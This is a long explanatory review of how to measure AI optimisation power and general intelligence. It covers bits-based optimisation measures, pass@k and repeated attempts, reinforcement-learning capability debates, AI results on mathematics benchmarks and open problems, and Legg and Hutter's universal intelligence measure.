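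Another fix is to keep the goal and record how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a game pays £0, £90 or £100, with equal probability by default. A system that always wins £90 scores log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. A system that wins £100 half the time and nothing otherwise averages 0.79 bits, though it wins only £50 on average. These scores depend only on the order of the outcomes, so they don't reflect that £90 is nearly as good as £100. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* concludes that comparing agents with uncertain results generally requires giving outcomes numerical values.

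The usual numbers are utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who chooses between gambles consistently, in a certain sense, acts as if maximising the average of some utility function. The function has no natural zero or unit, so it forms an interval scale. A good measure of optimisation should therefore not change when someone adds 90 to every utility or doubles them all. Altair tentatively proposed the growth rate of expected utility, which is its rate of change divided by its absolute size. A rise from 10 to 20 would count as 100%, but if someone adds 90 to every utility, the same improvement goes from 100 to 110 and counts as 10%. Altair suggested that utility might have a natural zero after all, at the point where a system has no resources and can do nothing.

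*Towards Measures of Optimisation* avoids the problem by measuring utilities relative to the worst outcome. It then calculates the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and takes minus the logarithm of that share as before. Treating pounds as utility, winning £100 in the game above gives a share of 100/190, or 0.93 bits. If the middle prize drops to £10, the share becomes 100/110, or 0.14 bits, so winning the top prize scores less when it is further above the second prize. Winning the second prize scores zero in both cases, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total. This is awkward, since the aim was to give more credit for a second-best outcome that is nearly as good as the best.

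The post rejects the formula because it depends too heavily on the worst outcome, even one that never happens. Suppose the original game also included a £1 million loss with probability zero. Winning £100 would then score 1.58 bits, the same as on Yudkowsky's measure, because the differences between the real prizes would become negligible. The post wrongly says that a change like this would wipe out nearly all the credit.

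John Wentworth had shown how to translate maximising expected utility into minimising the length of a coded message, which is measured in bits. According to the post, each extra bit on this approach is just one extra unit of utility, so measuring utility in pence instead of pounds would multiply the score by 100.

There may be no formula that satisfies everyone. Suppose the score of an uncertain action must be the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, and the scores must always rank actions by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then implies that the score is utility, apart from the choice of zero and unit. A measure that is more informative than utility therefore cannot meet both requirements. Yudkowsky's does not meet the second, as the game with three prizes shows.

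### Formal work in 2026

Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, replaces the ranking with a yes-or-no test. Take a set V of outcomes that are valid, such as texts that make sense or programs that run, but that have only a small total probability δ without the system. If the system raises that probability to P(V), its lift is

(P(V) − δ) / δ

Suppose δ is one in a million. A system that always reaches V has a lift of 999,999, and one that reaches it half the time has a lift of 499,999. Adding 1 and taking the base-two logarithm gives 19.9 and 18.9 bits. The first is Yudkowsky's figure, and the second reflects the system's failures, which a score for a single success cannot. But this measure ignores how far a result exceeds the standard of validity, and the evaluator must still choose that standard and the baseline.

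Chattopadhyay also proves an upper limit on lift. Let Φ be the share of V, weighted by baseline probability, that the system's internal model correctly identifies as worth aiming for. Let α be the largest factor by which the system can multiply the probability of any outcome it has identified. The lift is then at most (α − 1)Φ. With α = 1,000 and Φ = 0.1, the lift cannot exceed 99.9. Chattopadhyay takes this to show that a high score requires an accurate model of the world, including the system's own place in it. But much of this conclusion follows from the theorem's assumption that the system cannot make the outcomes it has missed any more likely.

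*Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) measures in bits how much each part of an AI system contributes. If adding a tool raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰, both success rates look like zero on a chart, but the tool has contributed 90 bits. Researchers can sometimes read such probabilities directly from a model instead of waiting for a success. In a test where a model filled in hidden parts of proteins, giving it a related protein as a template was worth 83.85 bits per sequence. Bits can also add detail when success is common. In another experiment, letting a system repair its output after feedback from a checker raised the success rate from 68% to 98% and saved an average of 375.41 bits per sequence. These figures are comparable only within one task and protocol. For wider comparisons, the paper recommends reporting the distribution, the budget, the unit and what counted as an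 observation.

Other work treats optimisation power as a parameter in a theoretical model. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines a "Boltzmann optimizer", which starts with baseline probabilities and shifts them towards outcomes of higher value. At zero power nothing changes. As power grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to the outcomes of highest value. If two outcomes start out equally likely and differ in value by 1, the standard Boltzmann formula gives the better one a probability of 73% at power 1 and 99.995% at power 10. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a similar parameter, which it calls optimisation pressure, for how far an agent may depart from what it would do without information about its goal. Such parameters are useful for proving what would happen if a system pursued a flawed goal harder, but they don't show how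 much optimisation power a real system such as GPT-5 has.

### Robust movement towards a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition does not refer to how improbable the result was.

One example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while it is running, the program still arrives at 1.41421. Builders working from a blueprint will likewise replace a wall that someone knocks down. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. Nor does a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a push.

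Flint's definition avoids a problem with Yudkowsky's measure. Daniel Filan noticed that some definitions would make a bottle cap an optimiser, since it keeps water in the bottle. A half-litre bottle holds about 1.7 × 10²⁵ molecules. If each would otherwise have an even chance of being inside or outside, the cap scores about 1.7 × 10²⁵ bits on Yudkowsky's measure, far more than the sorting program. Under Flint's definition, the cap and bottle aren't an optimising system, because a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in.

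Flint's definition also doesn't require a comparison with a world without the optimiser, or a separation between the optimiser and what it acts on. It can therefore cover a tree, which grows towards its full size even after losing branches but has no separate part that does the optimising. Filan had also asked whether a person's liver counts as an optimiser for making money, since the person couldn't earn any without it. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and compares asking which part does the optimising to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

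The drawback is that this approach doesn't give a single number. Flint suggests counting the dimensions along which one can disturb a system and measuring how large a disturbance it withstands. A ball rolling into a valley recovers from a nudge. A ball tended by a capable robot can also get past a barrier, so that system is more robust to obstacles. But flipping one bit in the robot's memory might disable it, a weakness the ball alone doesn't have. An overall ranking of the two systems would have to weigh robustness to barriers against vulnerability to flipped bits.

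Flint's test also needs repeated interventions, whereas Yudkowsky's formula can score a single finished result. For an AI agent that writes software, an evaluator could delete a file halfway through the job, change a password or break a tool, and see whether the agent still produces working software. An agent that recovers from all of these has shown that it can correct for disruptions, which a lucky first draft could not show. But the result depends on which disturbances the evaluator chooses, because an agent that copes with missing files may still fail when the customer changes the specification.

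## Rare successes, repeated attempts and the cost of search

A result scores the same number of bits whether a system reached it on the first attempt or the thousandth. This matters a lot for language models, because running one again can produce a different answer. Researchers therefore often report how success depends on the number of attempts, and sometimes what the attempts cost.

### Pass@k

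The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A system's pass@k on a benchmark is the average over the problems.

In practice nobody knows p. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 of 10 attempts. Putting 0.2 into the formula gives a pass@5 of 67%, but this method is biased. The estimate of p is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and because the formula flattens out as p rises, the low estimates pull the answer down by more than the high ones push it up. In 2021, Chen and colleagues, who were testing models that write code, used an estimator without this bias. It takes n attempts, of which c succeeded, and finds how often k attempts picked from those n would include a success:

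pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. A single estimate can be far off, but the average over many repetitions is right.

Changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose system A has a 1% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while system B solves the same 30% of problems on every attempt and never solves the rest.

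| Attempts per problem | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 30% |
| 36 | 30.4% | 30% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 30% |

B is the better choice for someone who will read one answer and act on it, while A is better for someone who can afford a thousand attempts and can tell when one has worked. At $5 an attempt, A costs $500 per solution on average, which is cheap for a new drug but too expensive for a spreadsheet formula.

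### What selection adds

Repeated attempts can produce rare results without any skill. Suppose a program draws outcomes at random from the baseline distribution and keeps the best. For one draw from a large space, the share of outcomes at least as good is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Minus the natural logarithm of that share has an average of 1, and the largest of n such values averages the harmonic number Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits:

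average score of the best of n draws = Hₙ / ln 2

One draw averages 1.4 bits. For 1,000 draws, the harmonic number Hₙ is about 7.49 and the best draw averages 10.8 bits. The best of a million draws averages about 20.8 bits.

A search result should be reported with the number of attempts. Suppose a system makes 1,000 attempts and at least once hits a target that covers one in 2³⁰ outcomes, or roughly one in a billion. A thousand random guesses would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it, so only about 20 of the 30 bits are evidence that the system did better than guessing.

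### Recognising a success

After 1,000 attempts at one problem, system A has produced about ten correct answers and 990 wrong ones. If nobody can tell them apart, picking one at random succeeds 1% of the time, the same as a single attempt. Pass@k assumes a perfect checker. In the practical version, best-of-n, a system generates n answers and a scoring procedure picks one. Its success rate cannot exceed pass@n, and it is lower whenever the procedure picks a wrong answer when a correct one is available.

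Even a good checker can be too weak for a hard problem. If a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, about half of the answers it accepts from system A are correct. If A's success rate were one in 10,000, about 99% of the accepted answers would be wrong. A checker that tests only final answers also gives credit for lucky guesses. On a question with four options, random guessing has a pass@10 of 94%.

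Programming and mathematics have unusually good checkers. Automatic tests can run a program, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. Business strategies and history essays have no comparable checker. Human judges are slow and disagree with each other, and a model used as a judge has weaknesses that a large search will tend to find. The highest-rated of a thousand essays may be the one that best exploits the judge's biases, so pass@k in these fields gets harder to interpret as k grows.

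### Does reinforcement learning add capability?

Developers now train language models heavily by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem, a checker marks the answer, and training makes outputs like the successful ones more likely. This usually raises scores at one attempt a lot. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the trained models could solve any problems that they could not solve before this training.

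They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after such training, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the model became more like system B: pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

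The original models may have been guessing. To check, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that each model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The original model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests. Making the trained models' output more random helped slightly but did not close the gap with the original models.

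Yue and colleagues' comparison with distillation, in which a small model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, is a useful control. A distilled model scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts, so pass@k can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve. They concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes models succeed more often on problems they could already solve.

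*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for curriculum training, which typically starts with easier problems and works up to harder ones. This might help because a model gets no reward from a hard problem it never solves, and so learns nothing from it. If it masters easier versions first, it may sometimes succeed.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a capability. Training that raises a model's success rate on a task from 1% to 60% adds a capability if the standard is 50% reliability, but not if one success in 1,024 attempts is enough. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, under the looser standard, even random text would include a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. They answer that their models succeeded within a practical number of attempts. But failure within such a number doesn't establish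 that a model can't solve a problem, since even 256 straight failures are compatible with a success rate of about 1%.

More frequent success also matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a job has 20 steps that must all go right. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time will finish one job in 10²⁰. If training raises that to 90% per step, the model will finish 12% of jobs. The original model could already do each step some of the time, but for practical purposes the whole job is a new capability. The experiments mostly used self-contained problems, and the paper suggests that longer training or repeated interaction with an environment might change the result. Its findings are good evidence about the models and methods of early 2025, but much weaker evidence about the agents of late 2026.

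### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, can build on attempts that fall short. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the program's output, and the better programs become the starting point for further changes. A graded score separates better failed attempts from worse ones, which a yes-or-no checker can't do. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve suits problems that involve constructing an object with good numerical properties, and that it is not a general-purpose solver. AlphaEvolve can improve the search method as well as the object, and often finds separate search methods for different phases of a problem.

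One set of tests covered matrix multiplication, where the aim is to use as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of 54 matrix sizes, improved on it for 14 and fell short of it for two. The most widely known improvement is for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications, repeated use of a method from 1969 needs 49, and AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48. Researchers also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in analysis, combinatorics, number theory and geometry.

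These shares come from problems chosen because a computer could score them, so they don't extend to mathematics in general. People also did some of the work. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve received short problem statements without hints, and that experts then reviewed its output, checked the numbers and filled in missing arguments over several rounds.

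### How success grows with the budget

Real systems usually fall somewhere between A and B. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 32 times on FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that each doubling of the number of runs added fewer newly solved problems than the one before, and that the share solved at least once seemed to level off below 50%. Pooling every run of every model available to Epoch raised the share to 57%, and Epoch guessed that it would stay below 70% however many times those models were run.

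GPT-5 is an old model by now, but the curve's shape has a general explanation. In the first few runs, the model solves the problems it usually gets right. The remaining problems have lower and lower success rates, and the model may never solve some of them. A second run still helped noticeably on the benchmark's hardest tier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs, but eight (17%) across both.

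Unsolved problems are a harder test. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, picked 68 unsolved ones that he considered significant and difficult. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on these 68 in which each model gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 of computing and 72 hours, and must produce a proof or disproof that passes a Lean check. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), while Claude Fable 5.1 and three other models solved none.

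The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, but the whole GPT-6 Astra run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and varied setups. These increased total spending about elevenfold, to more than $220,000, and raised the number of problems solved from two to five, for an average of about $44,000 per problem.

Larger budgets per attempt seem to have helped more than repetition. Astra solved the two original problems every time, in six out of six attempts and four out of four. It solved the three new ones in two out of four attempts, one out of three and one out of three. Each of those solutions cost more than the official $300 limit, so repeating the official test might never have found them. Most of the other 63 problems got between two and five attempts, 172 in total, without a solution, which is too few per problem to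 rule out a low success rate.

The Lean requirement makes the test harder than solving the problem on paper. An OpenAI model had earlier disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The written argument took 18 pages, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite. A model could therefore find a correct proof and still run out of money before formalising it.

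Success rates also depend on the choice of problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the paper behind the benchmark, mentions an earlier agent that resolved nine of 353 formalised Erdős statements, or 2.5%. That rate isn't comparable with Astra's 3%, because the larger collection was not restricted to important or difficult problems. By late October, Epoch AI (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI.

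### Famous problems as a measure

A famous open problem has advantages as a test because no model can have memorised the solution, and decades of failed human effort are good evidence that the problem is hard. But someone chooses which problems to try and which results to announce, and each problem works as an open test only once.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced ten results on long-standing problems, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000 in total, though the software blogger Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, took the figure to mean up to $2,000 per solution. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. eWeek, in *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, complained that "the missing number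 is the denominator". OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had acknowledged that the company also tried other major problems and failed, but it had not disclosed how many or what the failures cost. The success rate would be 50% if OpenAI had tried 20 problems, but 1% if it had tried 1,000.

Fixing the list of problems in advance makes it possible to calculate a success rate. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten unpublished problems from their own research, and gave AI systems a week to solve them. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*, credited OpenAI with five. Without a fixed list, even a huge number of successes, such as the 706 results OpenAI released at once in October, doesn't give a rate.

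OpenAI gave a much fuller account of its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, and it is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that it can, because a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force can reach unbounded speed in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

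The agents produced about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems they tried, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. In a post on the result, Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million, though the real cost of the unreleased model may differ. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars".

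People steered this search at several points. Staff began it after hearing a rumour that others had solved two of the prize problems. They assigned separate groups of agents to prove and to disprove smoothness, so they didn't have to know in advance which was true. About 100 agents solved a related problem, on fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new proof. They also passed useful ideas between groups and switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through. Because staff abandoned the attempts on the other five open prize problems, counting those as failures would understate what the system could do. But without this steering, the system might not have solved Navier–Stokes so quickly.

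In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that superforecasters had given only a 10% chance of AI solving any further prize problem by the end of the year. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) recounts how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late on. This joint success does not show that either Claude or a mathematician of Alpöge's calibre could have found the proof alone.

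### Solving and understanding

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners objected to using famous problems as a benchmark at all. They accepted that AI systems can solve major problems, but wrote that solving is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. People who solved famous problems almost always needed new ideas, which other mathematicians then simplified and taught until students could use them. If AI companies mass-produce true-or-false verdicts, the number of solved problems can go up without anyone developing, simplifying or teaching new ideas.

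This objection concerns construct validity. Solving a problem was a good sign of understanding as long as every solution required new ideas that people could follow. The Riemann proof is an example of solving without such understanding. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which several independent checkers have verified. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

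Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Interpreting an AI proof may take a whole community of mathematicians, and Nguyen doesn't think that is necessarily a defect.

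The medallists are right that a verified proof doesn't guarantee understanding, but AI proofs can lead to it. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture appeared in May 2026. By the time of the ten results, OpenAI could list five papers by mathematicians that had followed from it. One of them showed that another well-known conjecture, on sums and products, is false for real numbers. It is too early to know whether the Riemann proof will lead to similar work.

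## Universal intelligence: success averaged over all environments

A system that proves the Riemann hypothesis or scores highly in one search space has succeeded in a single setting and may be useless in others. Before Shane Legg objected that a tiny target can be trivial to find, he had worked with Marcus Hutter on a measure that averages an agent's success over every environment a computer could simulate. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) calls this measure universal intelligence.

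Legg and Hutter started from psychologists' definitions of intelligence. Some describe it as adapting to new situations, others as learning from experience or solving new problems, and Robert Sternberg defined it as skill in achieving whatever you want in life. Legg and Hutter noticed that practically all of these definitions involve an individual who interacts with something outside itself. Talk of success implies a goal, and the emphasis on learning implies that the individual doesn't fully know its surroundings in advance. They therefore defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They deliberately left out reasoning, planning and other specific abilities because they saw intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and a machine might get the same effect from abilities that people lack.

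### From the definition to a formula

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The tester uses rewards instead of instructions because an arbitrary machine, like a rat, cannot be assumed to understand language. For example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. If the guess is right, the player keeps the coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

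The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. "Computable" means that a program could calculate the probabilities, so games of chance are included.
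- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, and 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

Which of two agents earns more can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second is ahead by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter didn't want to choose one time scale for all tasks, so they capped the total reward in each environment. The time scale then depends on how the environment spreads that reward over time.

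The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A list of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it. The length depends on which general-purpose computer runs the program, called the reference machine. Choosing a reference machine is like choosing a programming language.

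The environments need unequal weights because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight so that, on average, agents benefit from preferring simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next, but 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests. An environment's weight depends on its complexity, which can differ from its difficulty. For example, an intricate environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

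This measure ranks Deep Blue below a very simple learner that records which actions earned reward after each observation, because Deep Blue can only play chess. If the shortest program for the game were 1,000 bits long, perfect chess would add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to Deep Blue's score. A learner that remembers two steps back scores higher than the simple one because it can learn, for example, that alternating between "up" and "down" earns reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its history, gives simpler ones more probability, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter weren't sure where humans would rank, but they suspected that people, whose brains specialise in handling human senses, might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

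### The choice of weights

Suppose that only three environments matter, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist earns the full reward in the first and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns half the reward in each.

| Agent | Rewards | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
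| Generalist | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

The specialist scores higher with the first set of weights, which is awkward for a measure of breadth, but the generalist scores much higher with the second. The agents and environments are the same in both cases. Only the weights differ, because the second set comes from a reference machine on which the third environment has the shortest program and the first has the longest.

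A well-known theorem limits how much the choice of reference machine can change complexities, but not enough to prevent changes in ranking. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with the help of a translator program, so changing the reference machine adds at most the translator's length to any complexity. A 100-bit translator hardly matters for a string whose complexity is a million bits, but because the weights are powers of two, it allows them to change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. In the table, no complexity changes by more than two bits, and that is enough to reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change, but expected the choice between simple reference machines to have little effect on highly intelligent agents.

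Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an unrestricted choice of prior can affect scores. A prior, which assigns a weight to each environment, is universal if every computable environment gets some weight and the total is at most 1. Shrinking all the weights of a universal prior to 1% of their size and giving the other 99% to a single environment therefore produces another universal prior. That environment can be chosen based on the first action AIXI takes when using the original prior. An agent that begins with that action gets no reward from then on, and an agent that begins with any other action gets the maximum reward forever. Under the new prior, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that begins differently scores at least 0.99.

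They also proved that any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, scores as close as you like to the maximum under some universal prior. The proof uses what they call a dogmatic prior, which puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy, but gives no reward forever after the first deviation. An AIXI agent with this prior will follow the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never tries anything else, so it never learns that deviating wouldn't end its rewards. Such an agent can score close to the minimum under an ordinary prior.

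Agents can be ranked across all environments only by weighting the environments. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and strictly better in some. If two agents' behaviour differs at some point, there is an environment that rewards the first agent's choice at that point and punishes the second's.

These results prove that universality alone doesn't determine which agents are intelligent, and that no theorem can guarantee similar scores on all reference machines. Rankings might still differ little between the machines people would actually choose. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to exclude them. Requiring short translators to and from a trusted machine could exclude them, but the choice of trusted machine would itself be arbitrary. Markus Müller tried to identify natural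 machines by how easily machines simulate one another, and showed that the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

Despite these results, AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but it may never learn about the ones it avoids. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration, such as sometimes acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis, can help. Exploration can improve the agent, but the measure still depends on the reference machine, much as optimisation power depends on the baseline distribution.

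Some critics reject the preference for simplicity, whichever machine is used to measure it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection seems reasonable if the aim is to predict how useful a system will be. An evaluator who cares about hospitals and software companies has no obvious reason to give them less weight than a game with two buttons.

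### Computability, cost, reward and the agent's place in the world

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. To know that a program is the shortest, one has to rule out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever finish. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity, although real tests can check for only some regularities. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence of having an ideal, but testers still have no general way of knowing how close they are to it.

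The formula also leaves out how much computation the agent uses. Legg and Hutter think a definition of intelligence shouldn't include resource limits, which are superfluous if reality imposes them anyway and wrong if it doesn't. If a rat had human-level abilities, they argue, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They also accept that an impossibly large table of stored answers would count as intelligent if it succeeded across a wide enough range of environments.

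The first half of this reply doesn't quite work, because the formula doesn't include real-world limits. The environment waits for each action, so an agent that needs a million years per move scores the same as one that makes the same moves instantly. Learning from fewer observations does raise the score, so the measure rewards efficient use of data but not of computing time. Anyone comparing real AI systems would have to add a limit on computing time.

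Reducing goals to reward still allows a wide range of goals, because an environment can reward anything from winning at chess to writing a good novel. But Legg and Hutter concede that the universe doesn't provide rewards, and that a separate system for judging outcomes would be more accurate. They put the reward in the environment for simplicity. If agents controlled it, the perfect agent could give itself the maximum, and the measure would be meaningless. Testing with rewards, as with animals, also mixes the ability to work out the task with the ability to do it, so an agent may fail because it never worked out what the task was. Having to infer the task from rewards is an unnecessary demand on a language model that can read instructions.

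Finally, the framework places the agent outside its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. People can switch off or retrain a real AI system, but Υ does not reward an agent for anticipating either event. The paper examines a variant, joint AIXI, that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts, and proves both positive and negative results about it. One advantage of separating the agent from its environment is that it keeps intelligence apart from possessions. The village idiot with the bank password would not score higher for having it, because an agent enters each environment with no history or possessions.

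### Practical versions

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, aimed to design a test for any system, biological or artificial, fast or slow. A tester could stop it at any time and get an approximate score, which would be more accurate the longer the test ran. Since a real test can only use a small sample of environments, they required each one to distinguish between agents, react immediately and be balanced in its expected score. They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure and gave complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter had. The test adapts its difficulty to the agent, and some of its four versions take time into account, which addresses the complaint about computing resources.

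Legg and Veness (2011) stayed closer to the original formula in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated environments by writing random programs in a slightly extended form of BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Each extra bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so a plain average of the agent's rewards already includes the weighting towards short programs. They discarded programs that ran too long. They ran each program twice, once with the signs of the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

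The researchers tested agents ranging from one that acted at random, through several versions of Q-learning, a standard learning method, to MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. Most tests used 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents ranked in the order the researchers expected, with MC-AIXI first. MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter runs, but the other agents kept their order. The results were similar when the researchers changed the number of symbols or swapped the positions of the observation and the reward.

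This is mildly reassuring about the reference machine, but every variation was a small change to one language. Legg and Veness expected that a language built around lists, such as Lisp, would favour environments made of lists, and they called their result "one data point". They also mention a trial by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than simple Q-learning in environments with three to nine states. Legg and Veness suspected that the random patterns in those environments suited algorithms. Whatever the cause, a test on which people do no better than such a basic program probably misses much of what people mean by intelligence.

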